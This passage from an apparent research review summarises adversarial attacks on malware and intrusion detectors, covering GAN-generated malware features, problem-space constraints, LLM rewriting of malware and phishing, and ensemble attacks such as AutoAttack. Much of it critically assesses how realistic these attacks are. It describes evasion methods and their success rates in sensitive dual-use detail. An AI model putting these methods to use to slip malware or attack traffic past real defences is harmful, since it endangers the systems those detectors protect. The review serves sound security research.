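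A substitute model takes the place of the usual discriminator. At each step, the attacker submits newly generated examples and some harmless programs to the target detector and trains the substitute on its answers, right or wrong. The generator then learns to reduce

L_G = E[log D(m')]

where D is the substitute's estimate of the probability that a program is malicious. Unlike AdvGAN's objective, this one has no term that rewards realism or limits the size of the change, so a generated example could call nearly all 160 functions. Hu and Tan see this freedom as a strength, because the generator can move its examples far from anything in the detector's training data.

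The experiments tested attacks on six kinds of detector, using 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware. In the harder of two tests, the attacker and the detector had separate training data. The table gives the share of new malware that each detector caught.

| Detector | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 91.81% | 0.01% |
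| Decision tree | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Vote of all five | 94.45% | 0.00% |

The highest detection rate in any test was 2.18%, for the decision tree on the training malware. When the attacker and the detector used the same training data, no detector caught more than 0.20%. The two tree-based detectors resisted slightly better, probably because a neural network copies them less exactly.

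Hu and Tan also adapted an earlier gradient attack, which adds one feature at a time, to use a substitute model. The random forest still detected 91.0% of new malware altered this way. Updating the substitute after every step cut detection of the training malware to 46.2%, but detection of new malware was still 90.1%. The generator, by contrast, had learned alterations that also worked on malware outside its training set.

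### Ten rounds of retraining

To simulate a defender's response, Hu and Tan then retrained the random forest on MalGAN's examples, and it caught 100% of them in both the training and test sets. When they retrained MalGAN against the new detector, detection fell back to 0% within one epoch, a single pass through the training data. They alternated the two steps ten times, with the same result each time.

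Pinot and colleagues derived this cycle theoretically, with each fixed classifier leading to a new best attack. But how quickly MalGAN recovered depends on what Hu and Tan assumed about the attacker.

Hu and Tan assume that the attacker knows exactly which 160 features the detector uses. They argue that malware authors could learn this by changing the function names listed in a program and checking whether the detector's output changes. This test might reveal what kind of feature the detector uses, but a commercial product may combine thousands of features of many kinds.

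The attacker also has to query the detector many times. MalGAN trained on roughly 16,000 to 32,000 malware samples, depending on how Hu and Tan split the data, and it submits a new version of every sample in each epoch. Recovery within one epoch could therefore still take thousands of queries. Each query in the experiment was just a vector, but a real attacker would have to build a program for each one.

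The attacker gets a copy of every new detector as soon as the defender releases it. This is realistic for antivirus software that anyone can install, but less so for a detector that runs on the defender's own servers, where the defender can limit queries or notice thousands of similar files from one source.

The defender could respond only by retraining the same kind of model on the same features. Hu and Tan do not state whether the detector kept the examples from earlier rounds, which might have made later rounds harder for the attacker. The experiment is strong evidence that retraining a detector on generated examples gives no protection against a generator that is retrained afterwards. It is weaker evidence about defenders who change the features or restrict access.

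Even under these assumptions, the retrained detector works only until the attacker adapts. Hu and Tan expect this to happen soon, because the attacker can retrain the generator quickly, while antivirus companies need a long time to collect and label enough new samples.

### IDSGAN and the features an attack needs

An intrusion detector reads records of network connections and flags those that look like attacks. *IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) attacks such detectors with a similar design, built on a Wasserstein GAN. The discriminator again learns to copy the detector's outputs, and the generator learns to produce records that the discriminator scores as normal.

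Their main addition was a rule about which features the generator may change. They used NSL-KDD, a data set whose records have 41 features in four groups. Intrinsic features, such as duration and protocol, describe the connection itself. Content features, such as failed logins, describe what happens inside it. The other two groups summarise recent connections to the same host or service, one over the past two seconds and the other over the past 100 connections.

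For each kind of attack, Lin and colleagues treated the feature groups that the attack depends on as functional and kept them fixed. A denial-of-service attack floods a machine with traffic, so its functional features are the intrinsic ones and the two-second statistics. The generator could change the content features and the 100-connection statistics. In a second test, Lin and colleagues also fixed 12 randomly chosen features from these two groups, about half of the total. The table shows how much denial-of-service traffic each detector caught.

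| Detector | Original traffic | Functional features fixed | 12 more features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.4% | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Neural network | 82.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.9% | 1.2% | 34.0% |
| Decision tree | 75.1% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Random forest | 73.3% | 1.3% | 26.0% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 77.2% | 0.9% | 71.0% |

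The attack nearly always succeeded when only the functional features were fixed. Fixing 12 more features restored most of one detector's detection rate but almost none of another's. The near-zero detection rates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that an attacker can freely set every nonfunctional feature.

That judgement is doubtful for floods. Suppose more than 100 connections reach a host within two seconds and all of them fail. The failure rate is then 100% over the past two seconds and also over the past 100 connections, because those connections all fall within the same two seconds. A generator that keeps the first rate but lowers the second produces a record of traffic that cannot exist.

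Lin and colleagues also report success on two rarer kinds of attack, in which an intruder gains access to a machine or raises their privileges on it. The training data contained so few of these attacks that the detectors caught only 0.6% to 12.7% of them before any alteration, which left little room for detection to fall. A drop in detection from 0.64% to zero counts as a 100% improvement in evasion by the study's measure.

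NSL-KDD is a revised version of KDD'99, a data set from 1999, so its records describe the networks and attacks of the 1990s. Lin and colleagues call their work an academic discussion and did not test it on raw traffic. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used NSL-KDD and the newer UNSW-NB15 to compare a GAN with two evolutionary searches. All three methods caused high error rates in most of the detectors tested. Alhajjar and colleagues also warn that both data sets have quality problems because of how their makers generated the traffic, how much of it is malicious and how small the sets are.

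In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) used the same two data sets, with much weaker results for the attacker. They adopted Alhajjar and colleagues' division of features into changeable and fixed, and trained their own GAN. On NSL-KDD, the F1 scores of seven standard detectors fell by 0.8 to 20.6 points. On UNSW-NB15, five of the seven scores fell, by at most 3.7 points, and the other two rose.

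The two studies used different measures. F1 here also reflects how well a detector handles harmless traffic, which the attack doesn't change, so it falls less than the detection rate does. The attackers also had different information. IDSGAN trained on the outputs of the detector it attacked, while Soltani and colleagues trained their generator against a discriminator and a fixed committee of three classifiers. Of all the detectors tested on NSL-KDD, performance fell the most for two members of that committee, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, and the least for the third, k-nearest neighbours.

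### From numbers back to a program

A detector uses a function φ to convert a program z into a feature vector x = φ(z). An attacker who has found a promising change δ to x then needs a program whose vector is x + δ. Usually no formula gives such a program. Many programs share the same vector, some vectors correspond to no program, and the attacker cannot propagate gradients through φ to find which line of code to change.

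*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on attacks that alter real objects, such as programs. The attacker can use only the transformations available, such as adding code. The altered program must keep its function, which the attacker has to check with tests because no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. It should also look plausible to an analyst who inspects it, and it must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code before the detector runs.

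Meeting these conditions changes features that the attacker never meant to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features, η. A sequence of transformations T therefore produces

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 0.5 and flags anything above zero. The attacker wants to add a feature typical of harmless apps, with a weight of −0.8, which would lower the score to −0.3. But the code that carries this feature needs a permission typical of malware, with a weight of +0.4, so the score is actually 0.1 and the detector still flags the app. Such side effects can also help the attacker, but in software it is usually impossible to calculate them in advance.

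Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on the real object can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. If the attacker also knows transformations that can produce every permitted change exactly, an attack on the real object is guaranteed to exist. Images meet this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but programs generally do not. A MalGAN vector that evades a detector therefore meets the first condition, but a working program with that vector may not exist.

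Pierazzi and colleagues showed that Android malware can be altered to lower a detector's score and still run. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector that reads which components an app contains, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malware. Their method copies pieces of code from harmless apps into malware so that the copied code never runs and the malicious behaviour stays the same. They estimated the side effects of each piece beforehand and chose pieces whose total effect lowered the score. They then installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which shows that the apps run but does not test everything they do.

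Every app that the software managed to build evaded the detector, a 100% success rate that excludes apps on which the code-copying tool crashed and malware that the detector had missed from the start. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter. The same attack beat a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. The extra changes hardly affected the size and complexity of the finished apps, so counting changed features had made this defence look stronger than it was. Hardening also raised the share of malware missed before any attack from 10% to 31%.

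This attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights, and used a search instead of a generative model. The experiment shows that there can be many working malware samples that evade a detector, but it does not show that a black-box generator such as MalGAN would find them.

Both attacks only add features. Pierazzi and colleagues point to monotonic classifiers as a defence against such attacks. In these classifiers, adding a feature cannot lower the malware score, so neither attack could make a detected program pass. However, an earlier test of monotonic classifiers on Windows malware found many false alarms and an average fall of 13% in detection. An attacker might also get around this defence by moving the malicious code into a harmless app.

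### Disguising whole programs

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *MalFox*, criticise earlier GAN attacks for adding function names to a vector without building the corresponding file. Their generator selects from three ways of wrapping a program in encryption, rather than outputting features. With each method, the original code reappears only when the program runs. Each can be on or off, which gives eight combinations, including no change. Another component then builds the file.

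Zhong and colleagues trained MalFox on 12,425 malware samples and 1,719 harmless programs and tested it on another 1,000 malware samples. The altered programs deceived MalFox's own discriminator 99.0% of the time. The more useful test was on VirusTotal, where 82 antivirus products and scanners examined each file. On average, 68.8% flagged the original malware and 29.7% flagged the altered version.

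Disguising the programs reduced the number of products that flagged them from about 56 to 24. Even the best-disguised program was still flagged by 15. Zhong and colleagues had classed a file as malware if at least one product flagged it, so by that standard every disguised program was still recognisable as malware. They reply that a typical user has only one or two of these products installed, and for such a user the chance of a warning fell by more than half. These results are still much weaker than the 99.0% achieved against a model that the attackers trained themselves, so success against such a model may be a poor guide to success against products they did not build.

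The evaluation does not compare the GAN with choosing among the eight combinations at random, or with using the same one every time. The fall in detection may therefore come mostly from the encryption, with the generator contributing little. Zhong and colleagues compare their 99.0% with 95.64% for an earlier attack, but the 95.64% seems to be a misreading, because it matches the rate at which one of Hu and Tan's detectors caught malware before the attack.

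### Traffic that an attacker could send

Network attacks face the same difficulty, because an attacker controls packets but the detector uses statistics computed from them. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes from Pierazzi and colleagues' work that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what an attacker can achieve.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured how well FGSM and PGD attacks work after the altered network records are repaired to obey protocol rules. For changes of up to 0.1 per feature, the repair lowered the attack success rate by 12.2 percentage points for FGSM and 15.8 for PGD, averaged over four data sets. Across all the sizes of change tested, FGSM's average success rate fell from 64.1% to 57.9% and PGD's from 52.9% to 45.0%. The attacks kept most of their effect even though they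 did not take the repair into account.

Altered examples that obey protocol rules can still lose some or all of their ability to deceive a detector when they are converted into packets. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that saving altered examples as packet files and reading them back weakened or erased the adversarial effect.

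Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, studied networks of connected devices such as sensors and household appliances. Their attacker directly changes only three features, all of which an outsider can control: the connection's duration and the numbers of packets and bytes the attacker sends. Features that depend on these, such as packets per second, change with them, while others, such as the victim's replies, stay fixed.

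The method uses no GAN. It moves each of the three features towards its average in harmless traffic:

x'(f) = Project[x(f) + ε·sign(M(f) − x(f))]

Here f is one of the three features, M(f) is its average over harmless records, and Project returns impossible values to the permitted range. The formula resembles FGSM, with the average in place of the gradient. The attacker never queries the target. The attack starts with a small ε, tries changing one, two or all three features, and increases ε for up to ten steps until a substitute model classifies the record as harmless.

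Before the attack, all four kinds of detector scored above 90% on two public data sets. Afterwards, the average detection rate was 49% for k-nearest neighbours, 52% for decision trees, 53% for random forests and 64% for XGBoost. Results varied widely with the kind of malicious traffic being detected. XGBoost's detection rate for distributed denial-of-service traffic fell from 100% to 14% on one data set and from 96% to 38% on the other. All four detectors' rates for backdoors fell from above 90% to below 10%.

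These rates are far from IDSGAN's near-zero detection, but this attacker had much less freedom and no feedback from the target. The setup still favoured the attack in one respect, because Debicha and colleagues split each data set equally between defender and attacker, so the substitute model was trained on data from the same network as the target. A real attacker would have to build an imitation of the victim's network, which would probably match less closely.

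The experiments also changed records of connections instead of sending new traffic, so the effect on the attack itself is uncertain. Debicha and colleagues describe the changes as subtle. In one data set, denial-of-service connections lasted between 0.32 and 1.05 seconds longer on average. But if a connection sends 100 packets in a tenth of a second, making it last one second longer cuts the rate from 1,000 packets per second to about 91. A flood that slow may no longer overwhelm its target unless the attacker uses many more machines.

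*PLAA* (2026), which presents an attack that alters traffic at the packet level, measures this kind of loss by comparing the length, timing and rate of traffic that evaded six detectors with those of the original attack. Longer gaps between packets help evasion but slow the attack down, while other changes speed up attacks that rely on being slow. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), which also moves attack traffic towards the average of harmless traffic, says that its constraints do not guarantee traffic that a real attacker could send. At full strength, its formula sets each feature it is allowed to change to the same value for every attack.

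Generative models can alter packets directly. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes DiffuPac, which places malicious packets next to suitable harmless ones and uses a diffusion model to rewrite only the malicious part until it blends in. The attacker needs no access to the target but needs a large collection of normal traffic that resembles the victim's. Altered packets may no longer carry out the attack, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) objects that existing attacks on real traffic had not been tested for this.

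### Language models that rewrite code and messages

A language model can work directly on source code, which avoids the step of turning numbers back into a program. *LLMalMorph* (2025) tested this on ten Windows malware samples. An openly available model rewrote the code one function at a time, with instructions to keep its behaviour, and the researchers compiled the results into 618 variants. The model needed no special training, but a person had to repair the code whenever a variant failed to compile.

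On VirusTotal, 72.7% of the variants triggered fewer antivirus products than the original did, though most of the drops were modest. Relative to the original's detection rate, detection fell by 31% for one simple sample and by 10–15% for three more complex ones. Against a single machine-learning classifier, the attack success rate reached 91% for one combination of sample and rewriting method.

Nobody trained the language model against any of these detectors or gave it their outputs, so this was not an adaptive attack. The variants evaded detection because they differed from code the detectors recognised. Unlike the GAN studies, *LLMalMorph* also checked whether the malware still worked. In four samples, at least 66% of the evasive variants kept their behaviour. If a third of the variants behind the 91% no longer worked, the real success rate would be about 60%.

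Smaller models may be enough to help short malicious programs evade detection. *SecRL-Prune* (2026) had compressed code models rewrite a single function in each of three malicious scripts. For one script, the number of products that flagged it fell from 28 of 63 to 12 with one model and 9 with another. Larger programs might change less, because a single function can make up much of a short script. Three scripts are also too few for a general estimate.

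Rewriting malware disguises its code better than its behaviour. The review *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 produced 400 variants of four types of malware. The researchers tested 160 of them on six antivirus products that scanned the files and monitored their behaviour. The rewriting only partly helped the malware evade detection. Behaviour monitoring was more likely to identify ransomware, while malware that runs without leaving a file on disk had the lowest detection rate. Defenders can use the same technique. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) uses rewritten apps to train detectors.

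Phishing messages are easier to rewrite than programs because a message does not have to compile. *SoK* (2025), a systematic study of phishing written by language models, rewrote the same 1,600 messages in three ways: free rewriting by a language model, replacement of words with synonyms, and rewriting by fixed rules. Detection differed significantly between the three versions, and since the source messages were the same, the method of rewriting must have caused the difference. Among the freely rewritten messages, those that detectors missed relied more on scarcity, such as an offer about to run out, and gave fewer explicit instructions. They still made the same requests as the originals, so a detector that looks for typical phishing phrases can miss a message that has been reworded but serves the same purpose.

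## Experiments with hybrid attacks

Most of the experiments described so far tested one method at a time, but an attacker can combine several. Researchers use the word "hybrid" for three kinds of combination. In a sequence, one method supplies starting points or data for the next. In an ensemble, the attacker runs several attacks on each input and keeps the best result. In a composition, the attacker makes several kinds of change to the same input, such as rotating an image and adding noise to it.

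### Hybrids among attacks on tables

A 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers 61 attacks on tabular models and puts hybrids in a separate class. The text gives 23 gradient-free attacks, 19 gradient-based, 15 learning-based and 6 hybrid, which adds up to 63. The tables list 21, 19, 14 and 6 respectively. By either count, only about a tenth of the attacks are hybrids.

Two of the six combine gradients with a search over categories. One, OMPGS, turns categories into continuous vectors, uses the gradient to choose the most influential feature, and then tries different values for that feature. The other, FEAT, extends OMPGS with a procedure that learns during the attack which changes are most promising. A third hybrid, the Constrained Adaptive Attack, combines a gradient attack with a genetic search.

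The other three attacks use trained networks. Kumar and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of encoders, each of which reads a record and outputs a change to it. Malik and colleagues extended the method to categorical features. Pandey and colleagues trained a GAN-based network to find a small set of vulnerable features, then attacked those features with Boundary and HopSkipJump, two search methods that need only the target's final label.

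Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that hybrid attacks can get past defences built against a single method, but they found little evidence that hybrids consistently do better than a strong single attack. To test this, a study has to report results for each component attack as well as for the hybrid. The most detailed tests of this kind used images.

### A transfer attack followed by a search

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) combines two ways of attacking a black-box model. A transfer attack, which is computed on the attacker's own models, takes one query but often fails. A search that repeatedly queries the target and is guided by its confidence scores succeeds more often, but can take thousands of queries.

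Their sequence works as follows:

1. Attack several local models at once with PGD. These models perform the same task as the target, but the attacker did not train them on the target's answers.
2. Submit the result to the target, and stop if it succeeds.
3. If it fails, start the query-based search from the failed example instead of the original image. The limit on the change still applies to the distance from the original.

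The third step is based on the idea that models for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, so a failed example may already be close to one that causes an error. The table gives results for AutoZOOM, one of the two search methods that Suya and colleagues tested. Attacks on the ordinary models had to produce the wrong label that the model had rated least likely, while attacks on the adversarially trained models could produce any wrong label.

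| Target model | Success, search alone → hybrid | Queries per success, search alone → hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 91.3% → 98.9% | 1,610 → 282 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.9% → 98.2% | 1,203 → 276 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 95.4% → 98.0% | 44,354 → 30,089 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 7.5% → 7.5% | 50,102 → 49,776 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 64.3% → 65.3% | 2,632 → 2,532 |

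On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the hybrid attack cut the number of queries against ordinary models by more than three-quarters. Part of the reduction came from examples that worked immediately, as 62.8% did on MNIST. For the rest, the better starting points reduced the queries per success from 3,248 to 770. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the examples worked immediately, so the reduction of about a third came almost entirely from the starting points. The ImageNet averages exceed the study's stated limit of 10,000 queries per image, so that limit must have applied to something else. However, the comparison used the same search with and without the first step.

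The hybrid attack saved almost no queries against adversarially trained models. Suya and colleagues suspected that ordinary local models have different weaknesses from adversarially trained ones. When they replaced the local models for CIFAR-10 with two adversarially trained networks, the share of examples that worked immediately rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the saving in queries rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Against the ordinary target, however, the same two networks reduced the saving from 77.1% to 35.7%. Using all five local models together did not solve the problem, because the attack then worked mainly on the ordinary ones, which are easier to deceive. An attacker who doesn't know how the defender trained the target would have to try both sets of local models.

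Suya and colleagues also tested the reverse connection by retraining the local models on the inputs and labels from each search. On MNIST, this lowered the number of queries needed from 282 to 194. On CIFAR-10, it raised the number from 276 to 459, perhaps because the inputs from a search are all close to one image and give the local models little information about other images. They dropped a third idea, using the local models' gradients to guide the search, after finding that those gradients were almost at right angles to the target's.

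The reduction in queries is greater for an attacker who needs only a few successes. The number of PGD steps needed to deceive the local models indicates how hard an image will be to attack on the target. An attacker who started with the easiest images would need about 20 queries to find 10 that deceived the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, compared with 101 in random order. An average success rate over all inputs therefore understates the threat from someone who can choose which inputs to submit, as many fraudsters can.

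### How much a second attack adds

The benefit of an ensemble depends on how far its members succeed on the same inputs. Suppose attack A deceives a detector on 60 of 100 inputs and attack B on 50, with 40 inputs in common. The ensemble then succeeds on

60 + 50 − 40 = 70

inputs, ten more than A alone. With the same two success rates, the total could be anything from 60 to 100:

| Inputs that both attacks deceive | Inputs that the ensemble deceives |
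|---|---|
| 50 | 60 |
| 40 | 70 |
| 30 | 80 |
| 10 | 100 |

If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, the expected overlap would be 30. An overlap of 40 means they tend to succeed on the same easy inputs. A weak attack that succeeds where others fail can therefore add more to a hybrid than a strong attack that succeeds on the same inputs as the others.

The order of the attacks affects the total running time. If A takes 1 second per input and B takes 20, running B on all 100 inputs takes 2,000 seconds and gives 50 successes. Running A first and B only on the 40 failures takes 100 + 800 = 900 seconds and gives 70 successes. But the ten successes added by B take an average of 80 seconds each, compared with less than 2 seconds for each of the first 60.

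The total of 70 also assumes that the attacker can check which altered input works. A white-box attacker can do this privately, but a black-box attacker has to use another query. A fraudster who gets only one attempt per application would succeed 60 times at best, unless they could predict which attack suits which application.

### AutoAttack

The standard ensemble for images is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed for testing defences. They wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new model, because many published defences had looked strong only against badly configured attacks. AutoAttack counts an input as deceived if at least one of four attacks succeeds:

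- APGD with the usual loss, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
- APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The second loss deals with a particular failure. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. In its simplest form, the replacement is

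DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 8, 5 and 2 with the first class correct, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the network look far more confident without changing any of its decisions, and the loss is still −0.5.

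Croce and Hein tested the individual attacks and their combination on 49 deterministic models. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, for four CIFAR-10 models. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Model | APGD, usual loss | APGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
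| Model that resists the usual loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Model whose scores change in jumps | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Model with the largest gain from combining | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

In a test of 10,000 images against the most robust model, the other three attacks together succeeded on only one image that APGD with the DLR loss had missed. Across all 49 models, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points more than its best component attack did, and the difference exceeded one point for only five models.

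The main benefit of the ensemble is that the tester does not have to know in advance which attack will work. A tester who used only APGD with the usual loss would have measured 89.48% robust accuracy for the second model, when the true figure was zero. FAB failed completely on the third model, where Square Attack did best because it needs no gradients. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

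### A gradient attack and a genetic search on tables

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, built a similar ensemble for tabular data. It runs a gradient attack called CAPGD on each record, then runs the genetic search MOEVA on the records where CAPGD fails. "Adaptive" here means that CAPGD adjusts its step size, not that anyone redesigned the attack for a particular defence.

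CAPGD increases the quantity

ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

Here ℓ is the loss of the target model h on record x with correct label y, and each ω is a domain constraint. The penalty is zero if the record satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. After each step, CAPGD also recomputes any feature that is an exact function of others, such as total debt. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case every change close to the original violates a constraint.

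MOEVA needs no gradients. It keeps a population of altered copies of the record and scores them by how close they come to deceiving the target, how far they are from the original and how badly they break the constraints. It combines and randomly changes the better copies to produce the next generation. This method can handle constraints that gradient-based attacks cannot, but it requires many queries.

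Simonetto and colleagues tested the ensemble on five neural networks and four data sets: phishing addresses (URL), loan applications (LCLD), intensive-care patients (WiDS) and botnet traffic (CTU). They attacked records from the class that matters most, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic. The success rates in the table are calculated from their robust accuracies and cover only records that the network had classified correctly. Running times are in seconds.

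| Data set and network | CAPGD | MOEVA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 88% (1 s) | 81% (75 s) | 90% (17 s) |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 61% (5 s) | 85% (124 s) | 89% (83 s) |
| LCLD, VIME | 96% (1 s) | 64% (49 s) | 96% (13 s) |
| WiDS, TabNet | 87% (5 s) | 83% (77 s) | 93% (25 s) |
| CTU, VIME | 0% (4 s) | 57% (107 s) | 57% (116 s) |
| CTU, TabNet | 0% (7 s) | 100% (157 s) | 100% (182 s) |

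Combining CAPGD with MOEVA mostly saved time. The combination was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone because CAPGD dealt with the easy records first. It also succeeded slightly more often than either attack alone, because each succeeded on some records where the other failed (477 for CAPGD and 953 for MOEVA across all tests). It lowered accuracy by at most 6.8 percentage points more than the better of the two attacks did.

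On the botnet data, which have 360 constraints, CAPGD never succeeded, so the combination had the same success rate as MOEVA and took 8–16% longer. More CAPGD steps did not help. When MOEVA was given 1,000 rounds of search, accuracy fell to zero for two of the networks that had partly resisted it, but two others still resisted. On such data, an attacker would do better to leave out CAPGD and spend the time on MOEVA's search.

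*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied the same attack to models pre-trained for use on many different tables. These were generally more vulnerable than the best of the other tabular models.

### When another attack is not worth its cost

Researchers also use overlap between attacks to decide which ones to leave out. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier version of the tabular ensemble, ran three attacks in order of increasing computation, starting with CPGD, an older gradient method. Simonetto and colleagues later found that CAPGD succeeded on all 132 records where CPGD did. They also considered adding another search method, BF*, but it succeeded on only five records that the other two attacks missed. On one network it took 10,472 seconds, compared with 25 for the whole ensemble.

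Larger ensembles for images show the same diminishing returns. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested one model with an extended version of AutoAttack, which raised the success rate by only 0.08% and took more than five times as long. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports that the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks caused most of the accuracy loss in its networks. A full test on 1,024 images took several hours on an A100 data-centre graphics card.

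Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, note that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train. They tried to get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single attack, by increasing

p_other − p_y

where p_y is the target's probability for the correct label and p_other its highest probability for any wrong one. The gradient of this difference is a weighted sum of the gradients of two common losses, one that moves away from the correct label in any direction and one that moves towards a particular wrong label. Their attack was stronger than earlier single attacks on adversarially trained image models. They still built two ensembles around it, so the better loss did not remove every reason to combine attacks.

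*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) chooses the members of an ensemble automatically. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) also explicitly weighed success against the number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the target model as one query. They started with no attacks and repeatedly added either a new attack or more queries for an existing one, whichever brought the largest improvement per extra query. Some attacks received only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because further queries rarely found a smaller change to the input.

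Scionis and colleagues then tested their ensembles on 13 defences they had not used to build them. When they limited the total length of the change, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. A well-chosen ensemble can therefore use fewer queries than a standard one and work at least as well. When they limited the largest change to any pixel, however, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 defences.

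### Defences tuned to one kind of change

AutoAttack combines different ways of searching for the same kind of change. An attacker can also choose between different kinds of change, and a defence trained against one kind may not resist another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested this by training a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples in which every pixel could change slightly. The network classified 71.0% of such examples correctly. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, the more effective of this kind of change and one concentrated on fewer pixels, with a limit on the total change. It fell to 8.7% when the alternative was a small rotation and shift.

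They also proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in some tasks. Suppose a record has one strong feature, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other in 95% of cases. It also has 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.02 for the first class and −0.02 for the second, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. One that adds up the weak features is right about 98% of the time, because their sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100.

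An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 barely affects the strong feature, but can shift the sum of the weak features by 400, from +200 to −200. An attacker who can change the features by a total of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but barely affects the sum of the weak ones. Each classifier resists one of these attackers and fails against the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error rate below 50% against the two attackers, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Real data may not have this structure, and their experiments found a milder trade-off.

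Training a network on both kinds of change helps it resist them. For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh generated one example of each kind and trained on whichever was harder. The resulting network classified 61.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could choose between the two kinds of noise. The best possible result without any trade-off would have been 66.2%. A similar network reached 65.7% when the choice was between noise and rotation. The computation needed for such training rises in proportion to the number of kinds of change it covers.

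*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautions that these accuracies might fall if the attacks were restarted from several random points, and says that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention doing this. However, Tramèr and Boneh's paper reports 20 restarts for the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

Training against one kind of search can also make a network seem safer than it is. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on gradient attacks under three limits. The networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which left many gradients at zero. Gradient attacks then failed under two of the limits, but gradient-free attacks reduced accuracy to about 50%. This effect, called gradient masking, is one reason to include a gradient-free method such as Square Attack in an ensemble.

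The evidence from tabular data is mixed. Simonetto and colleagues trained their networks on PGD examples, then attacked the networks again with the full ensemble. For one network on the loan data, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 63.0%, but for another on the patient data it rose only from 50.3% to 52.1%. The training also damaged some networks. One no longer recognised any of the loans it should have rejected, so its robustness on the loan data is meaningless.

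For malware, *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) gave the attacker several methods for choosing changes to a program and several sets of permitted changes. Li and Li used this mixture to train Android malware detectors, then tested them against 26 attacks. The training made the detectors much more robust to a wide range of attacks, but ensemble attacks could still evade them. Training against a mixture therefore protects against more attacks than training against one, but the resulting defence is still static.

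### Several changes to one input

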